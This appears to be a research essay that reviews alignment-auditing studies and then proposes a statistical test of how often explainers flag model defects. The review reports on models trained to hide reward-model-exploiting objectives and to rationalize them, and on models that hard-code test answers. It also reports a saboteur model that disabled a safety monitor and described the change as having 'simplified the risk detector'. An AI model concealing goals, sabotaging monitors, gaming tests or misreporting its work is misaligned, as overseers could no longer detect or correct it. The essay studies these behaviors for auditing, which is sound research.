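Later audits follow the design of Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, which imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that all 52 flaws were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.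 The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. The organizers later told them about one of the 52 habits and asked for its root cause and the other habits with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The fourth was the only team without access to the training data, where the others had found a small set of documents about the flaws. Training data may not contain such documents about real defects, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

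In the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the autoencoder features that activated. The organizers later found that searching the training data for the same sentence worked just as well, so the suspicious wording may have mattered more than the tool. A search based on one of the model's chocolate omelette recipes returned only other recipes.

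The features were more useful for explaining the omelette recipe. Some of those active while the model wrote it were about flaws in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to include chocolate.

### The model's own excuses

When an auditor asked the model why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave the vague answer that chocolate adds depth of flavor. This is a plain rationalization because it gives a culinary reason for the odd ingredient.

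*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and published replies from before and after the model learned to conceal its objective. In one conversation, the model had explained photosynthesis, given the same figure as both a percentage and odds, and recommended some documentaries. When the user asked about these habits, the earlier version attributed them to flaws in reward models. The later version rationalized them, writing that it found the odds format helpful and that the documentaries were "valuable suggestions".

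Concealment training also changed how the model wrote about an assistant in the third person. The researchers had it complete a sentence about the root cause of an assistant's inappropriate chocolate recipes. Before this training, the model attributed the recipes to the assistant's training. Afterward, it wrote that the chocolate might not fit, but that the assistant was trying to please its users and developers were working on the problem. This is only one pair of samples, but it suggests that training a model not to disclose its own faults could also soften its descriptions of other systems' faults.

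These are the clearest rationalizations in any of the audits, but the researchers had trained the models to conceal their objective. Before that training, both models readily disclosed the objective. The examples therefore show that a model can learn to excuse a defect, but they don't show that models do so by default.

### An automated investigator

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model agent played the same game. It could chat with the subject model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

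Pooling helped less than it could have. If runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. With more than four runs, a rate of 42% implies either that the agents tended to make the same mistakes or that the pooling step didn't always identify the right answer.

The researchers introduced pooling because single agents fixated on early hypotheses. An agent might stop looking once it has a theory and miss the planted behavior, or it might reinterpret contrary evidence to fit the theory, which would be closer to rationalization. The abridged transcripts don't show which is more common, because they all come from successful runs. They contain no clear case of the agent explaining evidence away.

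In one transcript, the agent instead treated a sensible-looking answer as evidence of a planted behavior. It had used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the subject model recommended bottled water too often. When it asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model suggested packing bottled water. The agent wrote "BINGO!" and took this as confirmation, though the suggestion could also have been read as ordinary caution. The agent was right, but it would have had better evidence if it had asked an ordinary model the same question.

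A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review the transcripts it selected. One subject model had a planted tendency to become peppier over time, and in one conversation the agent became peppier along with it. An auditor that adapts to a behavior this way might find it harder to recognize as abnormal.

### AuditBench

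In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing tools across many defects. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each version, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted the behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess to it in one of two ways. They trained one model for each combination of behavior, planting method, and training against confessing.

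The second stage of training was necessary because many of the models confessed to their planted behaviors when asked. In an earlier summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and that the stronger concealment training reduced this to about 2%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens of investigation and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if a second model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs per model for each set. The table shows the overall success rates they reported for particular tools.

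| Tools | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many prompts: | |
| – continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| – writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| – continuing a reply that the auditor began | 51.6% |
| Chat plus reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering the model's activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

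The special prompting methods helped only when a helper model generated a large batch of prompts. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger concealment training. For these, the average success rate was 22.2%, and 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.

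The five tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that methods based on internal activity were useful but fragile and easily confused in an auditing game that included decoy models.

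### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behavior. Good evidence often did not improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agents often did not use their tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could make the subject model continue raw text, they never did.

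Misleading output also distracted the agents. Models that the researchers had steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the subject model only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised.

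Finally, the agents sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One subject model had learned to hard-code the answers to programming tests it couldn't otherwise pass. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agents misread it as sycophancy.

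The programming case is a missed detection. The account gives no evidence that an agent excused the feature as one any capable coding model would have, although this is possible. In the enthusiasm case, the agents replaced the real defect with a more familiar one. This false diagnosis doesn't make the model look more sensible than it is, so it fits the claim that explainers prefer familiar explanations, but not the claim that those explanations excuse defects.

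Two of the planted behaviors could easily pass for good manners or good values. One model always flattered users in ways that its developers described as "sensible and appropriate". Another strongly favored animal welfare and withheld information from users who might harm animals. Using chat alone, the agents reliably identified the flattery, and identified the animal-welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs. This is fairly strong evidence that an agent looking for a hidden behavior will report one even if it seems benign. However, the agents only had to name the behavior, so a correct guess doesn't show that they classed it as a fault.

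### Verbalized activations in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders on the 2025 auditing game. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To succeed, the auditor's report had to show that the subject model knew its odd behaviors exploited documented flaws in reward models.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs when they had a verbalizer's descriptions, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is notable because the human team without training data had failed. These success rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13% and 42% because the auditor, its software and the grading had all changed.

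In a typical successful run, the agent got the subject model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the descriptions of its activity, some of which labeled the behavior as one of the "known reward model biases". Autoencoder features were less useful to the agent because they included one for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model flaws in general. The model rationalized the chocolate as a matter of flavor, the feature label described it without judgment, and the verbalizer came close to flagging it.

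The verbalizer had an unusual advantage, however, because it began as a copy of the subject model, which had been trained on documents that described these habits as flaws. A classifier that relies on water has never learned that water is a shortcut, so its activity would contain no such label. The result also depended on the layer, since verbalizers for a later layer often mentioned specific habits but not their cause, reward models.

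The auditing agents' expectations also affected their search. Agents did better with only the pretraining data, which contained the incriminating documents, than with all the training data. They correctly suspected that something was wrong, but they seemed to assume that misbehavior comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there when they could.

### Benign models and false alarms

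These success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. Every AuditBench model had a planted behavior, and wrong guesses weren't penalized. Suppose an agent submitted the same ten common suspicions about every model, including flattery, deference to users and self-promotion. If the list matched four of the 14 behaviors, the agent would succeed 29% of the time without any investigation. The large differences between tools show that the agents weren't simply doing this, but measuring their false alarm rate would require testing them on sound models.

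Even then, a wrong guess could be hard to identify. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models kept the quirks of the original Llama model. An agent might therefore report a real problem that nobody had planted.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each model, along with scores and a summary. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

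The auditor identified all five models correctly. It put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The benign models still raised some suspicion. One had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, which the auditor would have investigated further in a real audit. Two benign models are far too few to estimate how often such an audit would make false accusations.

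The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but for the other two models, these flags were missing from the overall summary. The average scores didn't help either, because the benign models also behaved erratically. If 10 of the 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for sabotage and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would be only 2.04.

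The agent therefore recognized the defect but left it out when summarizing, so anyone who reads only the summary would miss it. Treutlein and colleagues don't report that the summaries excused the sabotage, so the omission isn't evidence of rationalization. A summary of many feature labels or loan explanations could omit a rare warning in the same way.

When a user asked one of the saboteur models to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, the model made the functions that supplied the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists. It then gave its own excuse for the change, reporting that it had "simplified the risk detector". The memory problem gave it a plausible reason to change the code, but an auditor who read the edits could see that the monitor would no longer detect anything.

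The sabotaging models had not learned to hide their behavior. A model that made only small, deniable mistakes would be harder to catch, because no single transcript would be clear evidence of sabotage. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their agents do this effectively.

### Suspicious auditors and routine explainers

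The auditors in these studies knew to look for defects. A labeler or a loan narrator usually gets no such hint, so it has less reason to suspect one. An auditing agent that flags a defect shows that a language model can recognize one, but not that it would mention one in a routine explanation. None of these audits tested the effect of the hint, which researchers could do by giving two agents the same transcripts and telling only one that the model might have a defect.

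It's also unclear whether planted behaviors are easier to recognize than natural shortcuts. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may change a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural defect may be more diffuse. Many planted behaviors, such as putting chocolate in sushi, are also strange enough to attract attention, while a natural shortcut may not look strange. However, most of the planted behaviors came with training to conceal them, unlike a ship classifier's reliance on water.

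The AuditBench model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers is probably the closest to a natural shortcut, because it behaved normally until a particular cue appeared. Agents that could only chat with the model rarely found this behavior. When a helper model had the subject model write messages as many different users, some of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agents then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the weaker concealment training.

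The agents' comparison of users from different companies served the same purpose as showing the ship classifier a ship in dry dock. But the agents knew they were looking for a hidden behavior, which gave them a reason to run the comparison that a routine explainer might not have.

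## How to measure an explainer's flagging rate

The auditing agents knew they were looking for a hidden behavior. A test of routine explainers has to work without that hint, and it needs sound features as well as defects. Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods, but separately. The following proposal combines them into a test that a small team could run:

1. Collect defects, and confirm by intervention that the subject model relies on each one.
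2. Add sound features as controls, including some of the same cues in tasks where they are legitimate.
3. Run the explainer on all of them with its usual instructions.
4. Have judges code whether each explanation flags the cue, describes it without judgment, rationalizes it or misses it.

The worked example is an invented test with 40 defects and 100 sound features.

### Verified defects

The test should include both planted defects, which are easy to produce in quantity, and natural ones, which show how an explainer handles the shortcuts that models actually learn. Candidates for the natural defects include the copyright tag on the horse photographs and the parameter names that led Gemma to misread a function.

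To verify a defect, the team has to edit the input and see whether the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score does this for images. Many natural shortcuts will probably fall between their cutoffs for normal and spurious models. Excluding these shortcuts would leave only the most blatant defects, so it seems better to record each score and check whether explainers flag strong shortcuts more often than weak ones. A language model with a planted behavior can be compared with the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios designed to bring out each behavior and checked that the trained models showed it more often than the original Llama did.

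An intervention shows that the model relies on a cue, but not that relying on it is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues write that this judgment ultimately requires domain expertise. Each item therefore needs a short brief that describes the model's purpose and where people will use it, and the explainer should get the same brief. For example, if the brief doesn't mention that a ship classifier will be used in a dry dock, an explainer that accepts water as sensible context has made no mistake.

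The team should also check that the explainer's evidence could reveal the defect. Cardozo and colleagues constructed artificial heatmaps that were perfect by design, and even with these, their detector identified models with a shortcut only 82% of the time. It failed on pictures from other classes that didn't contain the shortcut, where the heatmaps of spurious and normal models were identical. No explainer could flag the shortcut if it received only such pictures. The team can check for this by giving the same material to a few experts, telling them what the cue is and asking them to point to it. If they can't, the item tests the evidence rather than the explainer.

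### Sound controls

Core features, such as a unit that responds to hulls, are the easiest controls. The most informative controls reuse a cue from the list of defects. Relying on water is a defect for the shipyard, but the same classifier could work well for a coast guard that wants to find photographs taken at sea. The team can show the explainer the same heatmaps twice, changing only the brief from the shipyard's to the coast guard's.

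An explainer can judge the water correctly for both buyers only if its answer depends on what the classifier is for. If it flags the water for both, it may simply have learned to flag backgrounds, and if it approves the water for both, it isn't using the brief. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar swap with gender and profession.

Some controls should be models that don't use a shortcut but whose heatmaps still highlight it, as Adebayo and colleagues often found. If the explainer reports that such a model relies on the tag, the error comes largely from the attribution method, so the team should count these false alarms separately.

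### Running the explainer

The explainer should get the instructions it would get in ordinary use, with no mention of defects and no revealing file names. Well-known test sets are a poor choice because examples like Waterbirds, or the wolf classifier that relied on snow, probably appear in a language model's training data. The team then repeats the run with one added sentence, such as "Some of these features may be defects," and compares the two flagging rates, which the audits did not do.

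Language models give varying answers, so it makes sense to run each item several times and average the results. But running 40 defects ten times each still gives a sample of only 40 defects. Defects from the same classifier are also not fully independent. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested whether language models can recognize AI-written text, accounted for similar dependence by resampling whole groups of texts from the same source when calculating confidence intervals. A team testing explainers could resample whole classifiers.

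### Coding the explanations

Judges have to know which cue to look for, but if they also know the cue is a defect, they may read criticism into a neutral sentence. The people who rated DEXTER's reports knew the cues were defects.

The team can avoid this by splitting the task between a judge and a program. The judge sees the explanation and the name of the cue, but not the brief, the answer key or the name of the explainer. It records whether the explanation mentions the cue and, if so, whether it presents the cue as appropriate, as a problem or neither. The program then compares these answers with the key, counting approval of a defective cue as a rationalization and criticism of a sound one as a false alarm. The judge only has to recognize whether an explanation presents water as sensible context for a ship, without deciding whether it is.

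Some explanations will both approve of a spurious feature and warn about it, such as "The classifier sensibly uses the water, though it may struggle in dry dock." The team should decide in advance how to count these. It seems reasonable to count any explicit warning as a flag, and to report how many flags came with approval or heavy hedging.

Suppose the run without a warning produces these counts:

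| How the explanation treats the cue | 40 defects | 100 sound features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a problem | 12 | 5 |
| Without judgment | 10 | 31 |
| As appropriate | 14 | 58 |
| Not mentioned | 4 | 6 |

The three main rates are then:

- flagging rate H = defects flagged ÷ all defects = 12/40 = 30%
- false-alarm rate F = sound features flagged ÷ all sound features = 5/100 = 5%
- rationalization rate = defects presented as appropriate ÷ all defects = 14/40 = 35%

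The rationalization rate is hard to interpret without the 58% approval rate for sound features. If the explainer had also approved 58% of the defects, its approval would have been unrelated to the evidence. It approves defects less often than that, so it distinguishes them from sound features to some extent, but it still rationalizes more defects than it flags.

Forty defects is a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

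[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of defects and k is 1.96. For 12 of 40, it runs from about 18% to 45%. Estimating a rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 defects.

### Can a language model do the coding?

Two runs of 140 items, repeated three times, already produce 840 explanations. Most teams will want a language model to classify them and people to check a sample.

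The definition given to the judge can matter a great deal. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared methods for deciding whether the 10,276 chains of thought in the earlier experiment acknowledged the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Cohen's kappa between the keywords-and-vote method and Claude's judgment was only 0.06, barely better than chance. Only the keywords-and-vote method counted an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2 cases. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models by one method and seventh by the other.

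Young attributes this to the difference between mentioning a cue and depending on it. The two-question scheme reduces this problem by separating mention from approval, but "approval" is still open to interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether "takes the surrounding water into account" counts as approval. Young recommends reporting a range of results from several methods, which seems wise here too.

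Judges also have biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists favoring an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. The last could distort a comparison of explainers if the judge is the same model as one of them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the judge's own answers may be better, so a high score alone doesn't prove favoritism. It recommends measuring how far the judge's scores differ from trusted reference judgments. For explainers, this means comparing the judge's codes with human codes for each explainer separately.

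Hiding the explainer's name from the judge is an easy precaution. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six language models choose the better of two texts, one labeled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. For creative writing, swapping the labels changed how often a judge chose the first text by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the judge. No judge mentioned the dates in more than 5% of its justifications. These judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are old, but the result is a reason not to rely on a judge's own account of its verdicts.

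Several judges can agree and all be wrong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that the usual defenses (using several judges, reporting their agreement and reversing the order of the answers) reduce differences among judges but not the errors they share. For example, language models' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. In a test of explainers, the judges might all code a rationalization as a plain description because it sounds so reasonable, and their high agreement would make the wrong code look more reliable.

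The team can measure the judge's errors by having people label a sample of explanations. The sample should include enough rationalizations to estimate the judge's sensitivity (how often it recognizes one) and enough other explanations to estimate its specificity (how often it correctly rules one out). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of the two, called balanced accuracy. If only 5% of explanations were rationalizations, a judge that never found any would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

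The same two numbers can correct the measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge recognizes 70% of rationalizations and correctly rules out 95% of other explanations. The measured rationalization rate of 35% is then corrected to (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 46%. If the judge's accuracy was estimated from 100 human-coded rationalizations and 100 other human-coded explanations, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 25% to 72%. The interval is wide mainly because there are only 40 defects.

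A judge may recognize one explainer's rationalizations more reliably than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state whether they calibrated the judge for each model or used one calibration for all. The correction also can't make the judge more accurate than the people who coded the sample, because a plausible sentence that fools them too will stay in the wrong category.

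### Ability and willingness

An explainer with a low flagging rate may be unable to recognize defects, or it may recognize them but have a high threshold for flagging them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

It assumes that each feature gives the explainer some amount of evidence for a defect, and that the explainer flags the feature if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for defective and for sound features, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

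d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the explainer doesn't distinguish defects from sound features. A positive c means it tends not to flag features, and a negative c means it tends to flag them.

For the invented explainer, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.12 and c is about 1.08. An explainer with the same d′ but no bias against flagging (c = 0) would flag about 71% of the defects and 29% of the sound features.

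Now suppose the warning that some features may be defects raises the flagging rate to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 22%.

| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging rate (H) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| Share of flags that are right, if 5% of features are defective | 24% | 13% |

The warning made the explainer more willing to flag features, but about as able as before to tell spurious features from legitimate ones. Someone who looked only at the flagging rate would wrongly conclude that the warning had made the explainer twice as good.

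The last row of the table shows what this means for users. Out of 1,000 features, 50 are defective. Without the warning, the explainer flags 15 of these and about 48 sound ones, so 24% of its flags are right. With the warning, it flags 30 defective features and 209 sound ones, so 13% are right. In the test, the figures would be 71% and 52%, because the team deliberately included so many defects. A developer who advertised those figures would greatly overstate how reliable the flags are in ordinary use.

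Greater willingness to flag features can still be useful if someone checks the flags. Suppose that 90% of defective features and 2% of sound ones fail a contrast test, as in the earlier arithmetic. Testing the 239 features flagged after the warning would confirm 27 real defects and wrongly count about 4 sound features as defective. Testing the 63 features flagged without the warning would take less work but confirm only 13 or 14 defects. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists adopted a similar procedure, first looking through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examining the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

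### Do warnings really work this way?

The numbers in the example are invented, but the pattern is realistic. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the same formulas to refusals by 13 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The judge saw only each model's reply, not the prompt.

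The average c was 0.30 with system prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasized answering. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. The differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent, with averages of 2.46 for the answering prompts and 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. More explicit prompts also led to more refusals without reliably improving discrimination.

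Refusing a request is a different task from flagging a feature, and each of the three proprietary models answered only 28–30 requests. The study still gives good reason to expect that a warning would mostly lower the threshold. Research on people gives similar results. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the definition of reasonable doubt in jury instructions affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that a game meant to teach people to spot misinformation made them more reluctant to call tweets true, but improved their ability to tell true tweets from false ones little, if at all.

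Adebayo and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in their experiment. Among people who saw concept-activation explanations, a warning lowered ratings of both the spurious model and the normal one.

### Limits of the formulas

With only 40 defects and 100 sound features, the estimates of d′ are rough. If the two runs are independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ after the warning is about −0.85 to +0.66, so the warning in this example could have made the explainer much better or noticeably worse at telling defects from sound features. The drop in c is about 0.8, give or take 0.4, so the explainer clearly became more willing to flag features.

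Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because their z values are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of features before calculating each rate. If the explainer flagged 12 of the 40 defects and no sound features, its d′ would be 2.07. With a single false alarm, it would be 1.66. A team comparing explainers that rarely flag sound features needs to test them on many such features, or one false alarm could decide the ranking.

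The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for defective and sound features. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption for language models' confidence in right and wrong answers, using a slope that equals 1 when the variation is equal. The slopes were 0.52–0.84.

This could reverse the example's conclusion. At a false-alarm rate of 22%, a change in willingness to flag would alone have raised the flagging rate to 64% with equal variation, but only to 50% with a slope of 0.6. With that slope, the observed 60% would suggest that the warning improved the explainer's discrimination.

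One solution is to collect more than two pairs of rates. *Represented but misread* changed the models' threshold by telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI, which should have left their sensitivity unchanged. A team testing explainers could likewise tell them different shares of defects and plot the resulting rates to show the slope directly.

A forced-choice test doesn't depend on the explainer's threshold for flagging. The explainer is given two features, one defective and one sound, and must pick the defective one. With a d′ of 1.12, it should be right 79% of the time. If it is but flags only 30% of the defects in ordinary use, it can recognize many defects that it doesn't report, and better instructions might help. If it is right only half the time, it needs better evidence or a better model.

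### Finding the cause of rationalizations

Signal detection theory uses only the flags, so two explainers could have the same d′ and c even if one rationalizes every defect it doesn't flag and the other describes its unflagged defects neutrally. The team can change one part of the task at a time to find out what produces the rationalizations.

| Change | Possible cause it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Replace feature names with meaningless ones | The name suggests a sensible reason |
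| Add contrast examples | The explainer lacked evidence against the sensible reading |
| Stop asking for a reason | The prompt demanded one |
| Offer the option "this looks like a defect" | The explainer's instructions left no room for criticism |

AlMarri and colleagues proposed meaningless feature names for their financial models. If "form version" becomes "feature 7", the explainer can no longer justify the feature by claiming that the version collects less detail. But it also can't flag the version of a form as an odd basis for a loan, so flags may disappear along with rationalizations. It would also help to test alternative names, such as "railway" and "car mirror" for the seat-belt feature. If the explainer flags the first and approves the second on otherwise identical evidence, the wording determined its verdict.

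**Contrast examples.** The explainer sees the usual pictures plus some in which the classifier fails to recognize a ship in dry dock. A comparison group gets the same number of extra pictures, all of ships at sea, so both groups see the same amount of material. If an explainer that otherwise rationalizes the water flags it after seeing the failures, it was probably making a reasonable guess from poor evidence. If it sees the failures, knows that the buyer is a shipyard and still calls the water sensible, a lack of evidence can't explain its answer. That result would be much stronger evidence of a bias toward sensible stories than anything an explainer writes about ships at sea.

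**Removing the demand for a reason** changes the prompt from "explain why each feature matters" to "state how each feature affects the output." If the demand caused the rationalizations, most of them should become plain descriptions. Developers could then easily fix the problem by rewording the prompt, and a high rationalization rate under the original prompt would be weak evidence about the explainer's own tendencies.

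The team can have the explainer choose among "works as intended", "looks like a defect" and "can't tell" before it writes anything, with the options shown in random order. Including a defect option mildly warns the explainer that something may be wrong, so it will probably raise the rate of false alarms as well as correct flags. The team should therefore offer the same options for sound features too, and compare d′ and c with the values from the original run.

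The same 40 defects appear in every version, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that dropping the demand for a reason turns nine rationalizations into something else and one plain description into a rationalization. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Comparing the total numbers of rationalizations, 14 and 6, would be less sensitive because it ignores which defects changed.

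The causes may also combine. An explainer might rationalize only when it has both a suggestive name and an instruction to give a reason. Removing either one would then appear to solve the whole problem. Testing every combination of the four changes on all 140 features would take 16 × 140 = 2,240 explanations, which is feasible for most explainers.

### Disputed labels and hidden defects

Experts will disagree about some of the defects. If 4 of the 40 turn out to be acceptable and the explainer flagged none of them, its flagging rate rises from 30% to 33% (12 of 36). The change is small, but the disputed items are likely to be contextual features, where rationalization is most plausible. The team should have several experts label each item without seeing the explanations, and report the disputed items separately. A language model should not write the answer key, because any preference for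 sensible accounts would then affect the key as well as the explainer.

Labeling defective features as sound can matter more. As in the audits, the explainer may find real problems that nobody planted. If two of the five false alarms were real defects, the explainer would have flagged 14 of 42 defects and 3 of 98 sound features, and its d′ would rise from 1.12 to about 1.44.

The team should therefore test each false alarm with an intervention. It also has to test a random sample of the features that were labeled sound and not flagged, because some of them may be spurious features that the explainer missed. If the team tests only flagged features, it can find only the labeling errors whose correction improves the explainer's score.

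### Planted defects and training to the test

The overall flagging rate depends on the mix of defects. Suppose 25 of 40 defects are planted and 15 are natural, and the explainer flags 10 of the planted ones and 2 of the natural ones. The overall rate is 30%, but the rate is 40% for planted defects and 13% for natural ones. The rate for natural defects matters most to a buyer whose models have natural shortcuts. It would be very uncertain with only 15 natural defects, so finding more is probably worth the extra effort.

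Developers who know about the test may train explainers to pass it. The crudest method is to add a sentence such as "this may not generalize" to every explanation. Graders can detect this with the sound features, because the false-alarm rate rises along with the flagging rate and d′ falls toward 0. Strict coding rules also help by not counting warnings that would fit any feature, since these don't identify a defect.

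An explainer that has learned particular cues is harder to detect. One trained on copyright tags and hospital tags may flag all small text in the corner of a picture and still accept the water around a ship. Testing it on new pictures with the same kinds of cue would not reveal this, so the team has to hold back whole kinds of cue, such as all backgrounds or all recording conditions, and replace them once developers have seen them. The team should also keep the pairs in which only the brief changes, because an explainer that has memorized which cues are suspicious will give the shipyard and the coast guard the same answer.
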